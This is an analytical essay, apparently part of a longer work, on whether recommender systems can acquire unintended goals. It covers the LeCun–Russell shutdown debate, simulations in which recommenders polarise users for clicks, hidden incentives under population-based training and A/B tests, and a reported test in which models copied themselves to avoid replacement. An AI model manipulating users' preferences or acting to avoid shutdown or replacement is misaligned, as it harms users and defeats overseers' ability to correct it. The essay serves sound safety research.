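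Adam Shimi's 2021 post *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* sets out the case that YouTube's algorithm could reach the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across most kinds of intellectual task. Hoang thought it highly probable that this would happen in about ten years. Shimi thought this less likely, but was no longer sure the idea was ridiculous. Better recommendations bring in more money, so YouTube has a reason to keep improving the model. Users upload 500 hours of video every minute, covering nearly every kind of human behaviour. YouTube's parent company, Google, also has the researchers and the money to build very large models.

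In online comments, Hoang argued that the algorithm was already quite general because it handled sound, images and text, learned preferences, wrote captions, translated and recommended. He thought the important properties were the quality of an algorithm's world model and its ability to plan over the long term. These are good properties to look for, and they overlap with the conditions above. The list of tasks is weaker evidence, because a company can run separate programs for captioning, translation and ranking without any of them having the others' abilities or a goal that covers all three tasks.

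Hoang also appealed to the orthogonality thesis. He argued that if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, we shouldn't judge an algorithm's ability by the simplicity of its task. That is correct, but although the thesis allows for a superintelligence whose only goal is watch time, it doesn't imply that training a system to raise watch time will produce one.

Shimi worried about self-fulfilling predictions. If YouTube shows many people a video claiming that a company's shares will crash, enough of them may sell to cause the crash. YouTube's recommendations have less authority than advice to a president, but they reach a huge number of people. Shimi cites YouTube's own figures of a billion hours of viewing a day, 70% of it from recommendations, but says to treat them with caution.

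A commenter replied that supervised training doesn't reward such predictions, because it scores a model on past data that the model cannot affect. Suppose 30% of the viewers in the log clicked on the video. A model that predicts 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that predicts 0.9 has an average penalty of 1.64, even if showing the video everywhere would have raised the real figure to 90%. Training therefore favours the first model. The reply works for a single training run. If a company did show the video everywhere, the next log might show a 90% click rate, and the next model would learn it. The prediction would then have come true, but training would not have rewarded any model for causing that.

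The discussion then turned to whether a system could learn about itself. YouTube has many videos about YouTube, so a powerful enough model might come to understand the system it is part of. Another comment compared this with animals that recognise themselves in a mirror. On this view, animals evolved a sense of self because it helped them survive, and they connect the image in the mirror to that sense. A ranker could learn every fact about YouTube's algorithm without having a similar sense to connect those facts to. In terms of the five conditions, the ranker could learn to represent shutdown from the videos, but they would not give it a reason to prevent shutdown.

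One commenter doubted that a dangerously powerful recommender would be profitable. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, cost about 6 cents per 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The commenter guessed that a dangerously powerful model might cost 6 cents per token, while a video maker earned 1 to 3 cents when someone watched an advert, so a recommender that expensive would probably lose money. The commenter then became less sure, because GPT-3's large improvement over the smaller GPT-2 suggested that a larger recommender might bring in enough extra revenue to cover its cost. The commenter also argued that YouTube wasn't trying to build AGI, so a rich company that was trying would probably get there first.

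In 2020, a participant in an online discussion of *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media, approached the danger differently and listed four features that make feed algorithms more worrying than most uses of AI:

- Very few companies can invest in them on Facebook's scale, so the most capable systems will be in few hands.
- They have a huge range of possible actions, since they can show any post to any of about three billion people.
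- The company gains from maximising the time users spend over a long period, so it has a reason not to discount the future heavily.
- Early failures or attempts at deception may be very hard to detect, especially if the company isn't looking for them.

These are sensible reasons to monitor feeds closely, but most of them concern how much damage a feed could do and how late anyone might notice. Only the company's interest in long-term use would help to supply a missing part of the objective, and only if engineers built that interest into the training. A company that wants to keep its users for decades can still train its ranker to predict the next click.

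### Does somebody have to build self-preservation in?

In September 2019, several well-known researchers argued on Facebook about whether machines would protect themselves without being programmed to. The debate began with *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), which Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador for Scientific American. They argued that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, whereas AI systems did not evolve and so did not need one. They saw intelligence as a means of achieving goals, not a source of them.

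Turner later pointed out the gap in this reasoning. Even if evolution always produces a survival instinct, it doesn't follow that nothing else can.

Russell made the same objection with an example in the transcript *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *q*, leaving the human alone is worth 1 − *q* and pressing the button is worth 1. The best policy is to press it, however small *q* is, even though nobody has given the robot an instinct or an emotion.

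LeCun first replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a super-intelligent machine with an open-ended objective and no safeguards. If safeguards failed, he said, people could change the objective, physically attack the machine, or build a second machine to defeat it.

Zador asked why switching off the human should be the best solution when other people might retaliate. This adds a risk that Russell's example leaves out. If pressing the button had a 5% chance of ruining the errand, pressing it would be worth 0.95, and the robot should do so only if *q* was above 5%. Russell replied that he was describing the problem as he had defined it. He was right about that problem, and it is enough to show that self-preservation doesn't have to be built in. But he defined it so that all five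 conditions held and preventing shutdown had no downside, so it can't show that every machine with a goal has the same reason to prevent shutdown.

LeCun offered Facebook's feed as an example of how people correct a bad objective. He wrote that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. He added that we cannot switch such a system off, because it operates inside a corporation designed to maximise profit. That may be true, but the resistance he describes comes from the corporation, and neither man claimed that the feed was protecting itself.

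Russell was concerned about what would happen if people kept building systems with fixed objectives and made them more capable. In his most relevant remark for recommenders, LeCun replied that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said developers trained each one in advance, and it then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective". He added that programs that could invent new strategies to achieve an objective existed only in games and simple simulations.

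Turner thought both sides were confused and should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system learns to seek it, given a particular environment and what we believe about the system's objective.

### How the predictions have fared

LeCun's description still fits LinkedIn's ranker but no longer fits AI as a whole, because language-model agents now plan and carry out long tasks on real computers, including writing and running software.

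AI models can act as if to preserve themselves even when nobody has deliberately given them a drive to do so. Futurism's *Drive to Survive* describes tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's models tried to copy themselves to another storage drive to avoid being replaced by a more obedient model. So Boudry's claim that today's language models are completely indifferent to shutdown is too strong as a description of their behaviour. People still disagree about what the behaviour means. Boudry regards it as role-play learned from human writing. In the Human Progress newsletter, one writer points out that models which resist in one test comply in another with different wording, and a respondent agrees that they have no stable drive but denies that they need one. The evidence supports Russell's claim that nobody has to build self-preservation in, but not his stronger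 claim that any goal would produce it.

Hoang's ten-year forecast runs until about 2031, so it could still come true. So far, the commenter who expected another kind of company to get ahead has been closer to right. The most general systems today are language models, which their developers set out to make general. Hoang was right that platforms would use ever larger models for their feeds, and some now build recommenders on language models. But much of the general ability in those recommenders comes from training on text rather than from decades of predicting clicks.

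In 2019 Russell also gave a narrower warning against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people, because the system would learn to manipulate them. Unlike the supervised training of an ordinary ranker, such training would reward a recommender for the later effects of what it shows.

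## Recommenders that plan ahead and learn to change the user

In *Human Compatible*, Russell applies his warning about fixed objectives to feeds. An algorithm that maximises clicks can show people what they already like, but he argues that it does better by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict. He suggests that people with extreme political views are easier to predict than moderates, so the algorithm would gain by making people more extreme. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* quotes him as saying of reinforcement learning that "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

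Russell presented this as something feeds were already doing, with serious political consequences. That is a much stronger claim than saying they would gain by doing it. People's tastes are hard to change, and the effect of one post on them is small and noisy. It is usually much easier for a recommender to get more clicks by better matching people's current tastes. It can also introduce someone to a new channel and get clicks on later videos without changing what the person wants.

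### The path through the user's tastes

Kasirzadeh and Evans turned Russell's argument into a causal diagram in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform and clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical data on both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable for the user's real interests, which the recommender cannot observe directly.

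Today's recommendations can change these interests, which affect tomorrow's clicks and therefore tomorrow's reward. This path from recommendation to reward has the same structure as the path through "still running" in the shutdown example, with the user's interests in place of the system's survival. Reinforcement learning with γ above zero rewards the recommender for effects along this path.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the recommender can influence the user's interests in a way that would raise its expected reward. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences.

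A system can meet the first definition without meeting the second. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists reasons a system might not act on an incentive to influence people. The system may have had too little data or training, the model may be too small, or training may have settled on a strategy that is good but not the best.

The second definition, like the test for a ranker that buries posts about its own retirement, depends on whether the system would behave differently if its action no longer had the effect in question. It doesn't depend on whether the effect is bad. Suppose a recommender shows someone a beginner's chess video because people who learn the rules go on to enjoy hundreds of other chess videos. If it would not have shown the video without that effect, this counts as exploiting user tampering. Carroll, Chan and colleagues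 make a similar point about software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which is supposed to change what students believe and would be useless if it didn't.

### A simulation with the effect built in

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a learning system would find such a strategy. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for every click. Its only information about the user is how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked.

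Training uses five users. The "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance each for centrist and right-wing posts. The "moderate left" user starts with chances of 0.3 for left-wing posts, 0.25 for centrist ones and 0.1 for right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user starts with a 0.4 chance for centrist posts and 0.2 for each of the other two kinds.

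Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the program multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, and the chance cannot exceed 0.75. The effect is based on research in which people who saw many opposing views on social media became more polarised, though the simulation's designers acknowledge that their version is crude.

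The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation and improves the estimates by trial and error. With a discount factor of 0.999, a click 30 steps away counted for 97% as much as an immediate one. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy, rather than the neural-network form that a large platform would need.

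With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence on left-wing and centrist posts, which gave it data on the user's leanings. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click on than at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whose tastes it could not change, it recommended centrist posts. The same three phases appeared with partisan users it had not been trained on.

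A calculation shows why this strategy gains clicks, and when it would not. Suppose each right-wing post shown to the strong left user raises their chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a fixed percentage. The percentages below are invented, and the calculation ignores discounting and the recommender's need to find out the user's leanings.

| Rise per opposing post | Length of sequence | Clicks with left-wing posts only | Best result if it starts with at least one opposing post |
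|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 30 posts | 12.0 | 17.1, with eight opposing posts |
| 8% | 5 posts | 2.0 | 1.8, with one opposing post |
| 1% | 30 posts | 12.0 | 11.8, with one opposing post |

An opposing post loses 0.3 of a click straight away, since this user clicks on right-wing posts with a chance of 0.1 rather than 0.4. Later clicks make up for this only if the change in taste is large enough and the sequence is long enough. If the rise is 8%, the sequence must have at least 11 posts, while with 30 posts a rise of about 2.6% is enough. At γ = 0, the recommender would never show this user a right-wing post to get more clicks later.

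So the simulation shows that a standard learning method can find and use such an effect without prior information that it exists. It doesn't establish whether real people's tastes shift enough to make the strategy worthwhile.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the trained recommender with a crude alternative, which picks sources at random for the first third of the sequence and then sticks to the one with the highest click rate. It earned a similar reward. They find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on the polarising strategy, even though a non-polarising one would have earned about as much. A platform that wanted to rule out polarising strategies might therefore lose few clicks by doing so. However, about three of the crude recommender's ten random posts would oppose a partisan user's views, so some of its clicks probably came from polarising people by accident.

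Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, went further by deliberately rewarding simulated recommenders for changing users' political beliefs. This is a different danger, in which a platform's owner chooses to manipulate users. Sparr says the thesis is not meant to prove that such tampering is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods.

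### Predicting how a recommender will change people

A company would ideally find out how a new recommender changes people's tastes before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this using ordinary logs of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The method trains a model on these logs to estimate a user's current preferences from their history and use them to predict their next choice. To test a new recommender, the method has it pick a list of items, has the model predict which one the user would choose, adds this to the history, and repeats. This forecasts how the user's preferences would develop.

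People's tastes change anyway, so the forecast has to be compared with something. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compare it with the user's original preferences and with the preferences the user would develop if the recommendations were random, which they treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They then take the items that users chose from the new recommender's lists and work out how much those users would have valued the same items under each set of preferences.

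They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. These users tended to adopt tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, which made them easier to serve. The table gives the average total value of the items users chose, measured in three ways. The "penalised" recommenders were trained on all three measures, weighted equally, and the others were trained only on the first.

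| Recommender | By users' current tastes | By their original tastes | By their tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised reinforcement learner got the most engagement, but with items that had slightly negative value by its users' original preferences. It drove most users towards the same small range of tastes. Training the recommender to be myopic weakened this shift but did not prevent it.

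With the penalty, the reinforcement learner stayed much closer to what users originally liked. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The penalised systems also trained on the measures in the last two columns, so their higher scores there show that the penalty works as designed, but not that it singles out harmful changes.

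Those results rely on the users' true dynamics, which a real company would not know. When Carroll, Dragan and colleagues instead trained and evaluated the recommenders with a model learned from logs, the penalised reinforcement learner still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the unpenalised learner's estimated total over the three measures was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A company using this method might therefore identify the worse system but underestimate how bad it was.

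Like Kasirzadeh and Evans, they designed the simulation so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and they warn that not all real settings will be like this. They also say that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

### Removing the incentive, and what that costs

The simplest remedy is to keep training myopic by setting γ to 0. This removes the reward for influencing later clicks, but it also removes the reward for any other effect that takes time. Myopic training doesn't reward a recommender for choosing a good documentary over clickbait that gets one click and disappoints the user. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that reducing clickbait was one of the original reasons platforms became interested in long-term measures. A company may also unintentionally reintroduce long-term incentives when it tunes and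 compares versions of a myopic system.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt try to keep the long horizon and remove only the credit for reward gained by changing the user's preferences. They call a state "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The training objective counts an action's effects on later reward, except for effects that pass through the delicate state.

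They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. To train the new kind of agent, the designers calculate its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. The agent then gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent will use the short way, because it still responds to where the person actually is.

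For a recommender, this means scoring future clicks as if the recommendations had not affected the user's preferences. The recommender can still be rewarded for serving people well enough that they come back. In the simulated recommender mentioned earlier, the smaller drift in preferences came with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time.

The designers could easily calculate this score there because they controlled everything. With real users, nobody can observe what someone would have clicked on if a month of recommendations had not changed their tastes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that experiments cannot establish these path-specific effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. Someone also has to decide which parts of a person count as delicate.

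Removing the incentive is also safe only if accidental changes are unlikely to do harm. In the simulation, preferences drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random. If the posts that interest someone most also radicalise them, a recommender could radicalise them by showing those posts, even if it gained nothing from the change.

Another option is to learn a model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the clicks that the frozen model predicts. The earlier two-day example used this kind of scoring. This is a special case of the path-specific approach, and the frozen model goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed. A recommender with a frozen model would keep showing that user very little politics. To update the model safely, a company would have to separate changes that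 the feed caused from changes that would have happened anyway, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that all of these methods overlook whether users welcome the change. People have preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A feed that gradually got him to enjoy mushrooms would change his tastes in a way he wants, but a penalty on all change would discourage the feed from doing this. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell people how an item might change them and ask for their consent.

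This would need the kind of forecast that is still unreliable. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could also influence the answers by changing people's preferences about their preferences. Even if the answers were honest, the company might not want them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, but a platform that earns money from their time has a reason not to ask.

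### What platforms have put into use

Several large platforms have used reinforcement learning, though usually over much shorter periods than Russell's argument suggests. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) reports that Facebook used it to make people more likely to click on push notifications. It also lists TikTok, Pandora, Instagram and YouTube among the platforms that use data from their interactions with users to choose a recommendation policy, but the list doesn't show how far ahead any of their systems planned.

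YouTube's system learned from logs of videos that an earlier recommender had chosen to show. If that recommender mostly showed poor videos, most of the recorded clicks will be on poor videos. YouTube's engineers corrected for this by giving more weight to logged choices that the new policy would make more often than the old one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a small test with ten items, in which the old policy favoured the worst ones. The new policy found the best item with the correction but settled on mediocre ones without it. YouTube's engineers also tested the correction on live traffic.

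More recent tests mostly cover a single visit. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a live test on 40 million users of a video platform, which compared a policy trained on rewards over a whole session with one that optimised only one step ahead. The session-trained policy increased the number of videos people watched by 8.85% and the number they watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, which are large effects for a mature platform.

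*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a Kuaishou system that looks further ahead, learning the long-run value of connecting a viewer with a particular video maker. The company tried it on a fifth of the users of its short-video feed in late 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The retention gain is worth having at Kuaishou's scale, but it isn't evidence that the system had found a powerful way to change people.

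A company can also reward later effects without reinforcement learning. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest does this in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They say running reinforcement learning in a live recommender "remains difficult" because it needs a lot of data, has to choose among a huge number of items, and depends on rewards that may suit one part of the site but not another. A user's return weeks later is also a rare and noisy signal, and it is hard to tell which recommendation caused it.

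Pinterest's engineers therefore looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts a later return. They studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of two weeks, about 4% of whom soon became active on at least three days a week. Saving posts and following a chain of related posts predicted this change. People who skimmed many topics were less likely to make it, after the engineers allowed for how much each person had seen.

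They then scored each recommendation on what the user did afterwards, up to the end of the visit. The score adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow, with less weight on later ones. It is lower for posts that people open and abandon within a second. An ordinary supervised model can learn to predict such scores, and Pinterest now uses them in its home feed, related posts, search and notifications. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes another Pinterest project, which trained on whether people returned to saved posts within a day or a week. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited posts rose by around 1%.

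We can't judge how far ahead a recommender optimises by the name of its training method. Pinterest's models reward later behaviour with little or no reinforcement learning. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) examine OneRec and OxygenREC, two deployed recommenders that do use reinforcement learning. They conclude that the training only aligns the recommender with a separate model that scores items, and doesn't optimise long-term reward.

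Matveev and colleagues, who work at the AI division of the Russian internet company VK, built a music recommender that looks ahead. Its reward is 1 for a like, plus 0.1 if the listener plays the whole track, and a discount factor of 0.9 makes later rewards count for less. In one version, the system considers several possible next tracks, uses a model of the listener to simulate the responses to each, and plays the track with the highest predicted total. This is planning in a fairly plain sense, which an ordinary ranker does not do. Matveev and colleagues tested the system on a public set of listening records, with no live users.

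### Has a deployed recommender learned to change its users?

Nobody appears to have shown that a recommender in public use plans to change its users' tastes to increase later engagement. The company tests measure clicks, watch time and return visits. A policy that looks ahead over a session could improve all three by ordering videos better, for example by not showing three similar ones in a row. To show user tampering, researchers would also have to show that tastes changed and that the system chose its recommendations because they would cause that change.

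Checking for tampering under the second definition requires a copy of the system trained in a world where recommendations don't influence people. A company could attempt this with simulated users, but the result would only be as good as the simulation. Outside researchers usually can't try even that, because platforms keep their models private. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that companies have little reason to publish evidence of manipulation by their own products.

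Some indirect evidence suggests that recommenders learn to exploit people's reactions. Platforms have had to demote clickbait and posts that make people angry, which suggests that their systems had learned to promote them. But a myopic system would also promote such posts if they got more clicks today, and the behaviour of other users and publishers may explain part of the pattern. So this evidence doesn't show whether any recommender has made people angrier to get more clicks later.

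Russell's claim about what feeds have already done is unproven, but his argument about incentives holds up well. The simulations make it plausible that a recommender with a long enough horizon would learn to change its users if that worked. The published tests used horizons of sessions or weeks, which leave less time for slow changes in someone's politics than a horizon of years would.

### Why this is still not self-preservation

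A recommender that polarises a user to get more clicks is pursuing an instrumental goal, which goes beyond what an ordinary ranker does. But the goal is to change the user, and the recommender could pursue it without any representation of its own shutdown.

Long-horizon training clearly supplies the first of the five conditions, an objective that depends on future steps. It also supplies part of the fifth, because the system can find a strategy whose benefits come several steps later, but only when the events involved appear in its training data or in its model of the user. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, every sequence ran for 30 posts, whatever the recommender did. VK's music recommender trained on sessions that ended when the run of recommended tracks ended. Neither system trained on a case in which engineers switched it off, so neither could learn which recommendations made that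 less likely.

The second condition, that survival makes a difference to the objective, still fails because, as before, training treats the recommender as running until the sequence ends. The third and fourth are also unchanged, because a longer horizon gives the recommender no data on the engineers' plans and no new way to influence them.

Something close to self-preservation does appear in how a recommender treats its user. When a listener closes the app, the rewards stop, much as they would if someone switched off the recommender. The earlier formula for preventing a shutdown applies if *q* is the chance that the listener leaves, so playing a slightly less popular track can be worthwhile if it keeps the listener there. Training can therefore produce a system that is very good at stopping people from leaving but would behave no differently on the day before its own retirement.

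For the recommender to develop self-preservation, the company would have to make shutdown part of its training. Suppose a training sequence ended whenever engineers replaced the recommender, the replacement's clicks were not counted, and the inputs included some sign that a replacement was coming. If certain recommendations then made replacement less likely, the training method that found the polarising strategy could find those recommendations too.

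## How selection and training can bring in goals nobody specified

Companies regularly replace rankers after comparing versions on live users, but an ordinary ranker's training includes no examples of a ranker being replaced. Any process that compares trained versions of a system and keeps the better ones is an **outer loop**, and the training of each version is the inner loop. An outer loop can favour behaviour that the inner loop never rewards, including behaviour that engineers hoped to prevent by keeping the training myopic.

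### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) contains the main experiments on this problem. **Auto-induced distributional shift** is a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. For example, if a feed shows people a lot of politics and they become more interested in it, the feed has changed its own later data.

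A system can change the data it later receives, and this can be good. A collision alarm that works well leads to fewer collisions, so fewer appear in its later data. But a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score either by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, for example by driving away the unpredictable ones.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for some behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance, and *absent* otherwise. A present incentive is *hidden* if the system would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training and a large enough model. Otherwise, it is *revealed*. A system may still fail to act on a revealed incentive because of too little data or bad luck.

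Training a ranker once on an old log gives it no incentive to change users. Retraining it every day on fresh responses creates that incentive, but the incentive stays hidden as long as training gives today's model no credit for how users respond tomorrow. Long-horizon training revealed the incentive in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

Machine learning researchers often hide incentives from a model as a precaution. For example, they keep test data away from it so that it can't raise its score by memorising the answers. This precaution can fail unnoticed, because a change to the training method can reveal an incentive even when the objective stays the same.

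### A prisoner's dilemma against the past

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows the learner's reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward but takes a full point off the next one, so cooperating is worthwhile if the discount factor is above 0.5. A learner that always defects averages −1/2 per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The learners in the test had a discount factor of 0, so they were supposed to defect. Cooperation counts as a failure here because the learner gives up reward now to improve its own position later, which myopic training is meant to prevent.

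Each learner's policy was a single number, its probability of defecting. Under ordinary myopic training, the learners almost always ended up defecting, as intended.

The researchers then added **population-based training**, an existing method for tuning neural networks that trains many learners side by side. At set intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's score was its reward in the last round of the interval. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated.

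A learner that defects with a fixed probability *p* earns an average of −*p*/2 per round, which is −0.45 if it defects 90% of the time and −0.05 if it defects 10% of the time. Myopic training pushes every learner towards defecting, but the copying step keeps removing the learners that defect most because they earn the least. A larger population makes it more likely that a few learners happen to cooperate a lot, and shorter intervals between copying steps give the outer loop more chances to copy them.

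A different outer loop, which adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over an interval, also produced cooperation, but only if the interval was longer than one round. Population-based training did so even when the interval was a single round. Krueger and colleagues think this is because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too. It therefore tends to earn 0, while one that usually defects tends to earn −1/2, so the cooperator scores higher even in a single round.

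The same correlation sometimes misled Q-learning with no outer loop at all. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2. But a learner that mostly repeats its last move rarely gets data on switching. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, despite a discount factor of 0. In a larger set of 30 runs, ten failed. These failures occurred only when the researchers gave the learner one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated; without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. A discount factor of 0 therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour under every starting set-up.

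A second test used supervised learning, which is closer to how companies train an ordinary ranker. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best prediction for each was 0. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly 0 next time and so easy to predict. Such a bad guess added at least 0.25 to the average squared error immediately but removed error later. Ordinary training did not produce these bad guesses, while population-based training with a large population often did.

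### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues then built a simple news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article. The user's interest in the top article's topic always rises, an assumption based on research in which people found a claim more believable if they had seen it before. Users are also more likely to come back if they like the top article.

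The recommender was a small neural network trained with supervised learning to predict which article each user would pick. The researchers ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using 20 recommenders at a time and comparing them every ten steps on accuracy alone.

The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and made those interests change more overall. In these simulations, the site's users were typically all of one type after a few hundred steps.

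Some of this drift would have happened anyway, because Krueger and colleagues built it into the simulation. To isolate the outer loop's effect, they compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop caused less drift than the others below about 60% accuracy, and more above it. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive. If this also holds outside the simulation, a company could test a weak recommender, find nothing wrong, and then see the problem appear as the system improved. The results also depended on the simulation's settings, particularly on the mix of users changing faster than each type's interests.

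A remedy called **context swapping** moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment then benefits the next learner instead of itself, so the outer loop is less likely to select it. In both of the simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to its level under ordinary training, although small populations with very short intervals still showed it up to 20% of the time.

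Swapping did not work in the news feed. It made no significant difference to the drift when the outer loop was in place, and mainly slowed learning when it wasn't. The researchers think this is because the copies become less alike as their users change, so a recommender that fits one audience may be wrong for the next. This is a serious limitation, since real audiences differ too.

### How closely do A/B tests resemble this?

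In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of its feed to different groups of users and keeps the one with better results. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that a company can reintroduce long-term incentives when it compares myopic systems. Their warning applies to A/B tests because the length of the test works like a time horizon.

Suppose version A gets 100 clicks per user every week. Version B gets only 99 in its first week, but it gradually changes its users' tastes, and its weekly clicks per user rise by one each week. A wins a one-week test. The totals are equal at 300 after three weeks, and B wins a four-week test by 402 to 400. Both versions could be myopic rankers trained only to predict the next click.

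To measure whether people come back, a company has to keep each user on the same version throughout the test, so each version benefits from any changes it makes to its own users. Moving users to a different version every day would be a form of context swapping, but the company couldn't tell which version brought them back a month later.

In other ways, an A/B test is a much weaker outer loop. The populations in the prisoner's dilemma had up to 1,000 learners and frequent rounds of copying, whereas a company usually compares a few versions over days or weeks. Population-based training also copies what a learner has learned. Krueger and colleagues point out that most tuning methods only adjust settings such as the learning rate, and therefore have less control over the result.

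Frequent retraining weakens the selection further, because a version may win partly through an accident of training that disappears when engineers retrain the model on new data. The ranking formula, the training labels and the model's design are more likely to survive. A/B tests would therefore most plausibly favour systems that change their users by selecting something like the weights in the ranking formula. For example, engineers might try many weights for replies, keep the one that raises monthly use the most, and never find out that it works by making people angrier.

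Retraining alone is not an outer loop in this sense. Users' tastes can drift from one round to the next, but nothing in the process selects a model for causing that drift. The choice of metric is closer to an outer loop, though it is slow and depends on people's judgement. Managers may keep a metric because it has been rising, or drop it because they dislike what it rewards, as LeCun said Facebook did with clicks and time spent.

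A/B tests can therefore reward the same kind of behaviour as population-based training, but probably much more weakly. We can't infer from the toy news feed how much this matters on a real platform. A company could find out more by checking whether the versions that win its longer tests change users' tastes more than the losing versions do.

### Versions that are hard to remove

A version of a ranker that loses an A/B test stops running, so these tests select which versions survive, even though survival plays no part in the training objective.

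Suppose a company runs many feeds in different countries and reviews each one every quarter. Half are easy to replace, and each of these has a 50% chance of being replaced at every review. The other half would be disruptive to replace, so each has only a 10% chance. After a year, about 6% of the first group and 66% of the second are still running. The second group then makes up about 91% of the original feeds that remain, even though no feed did anything to avoid being replaced.

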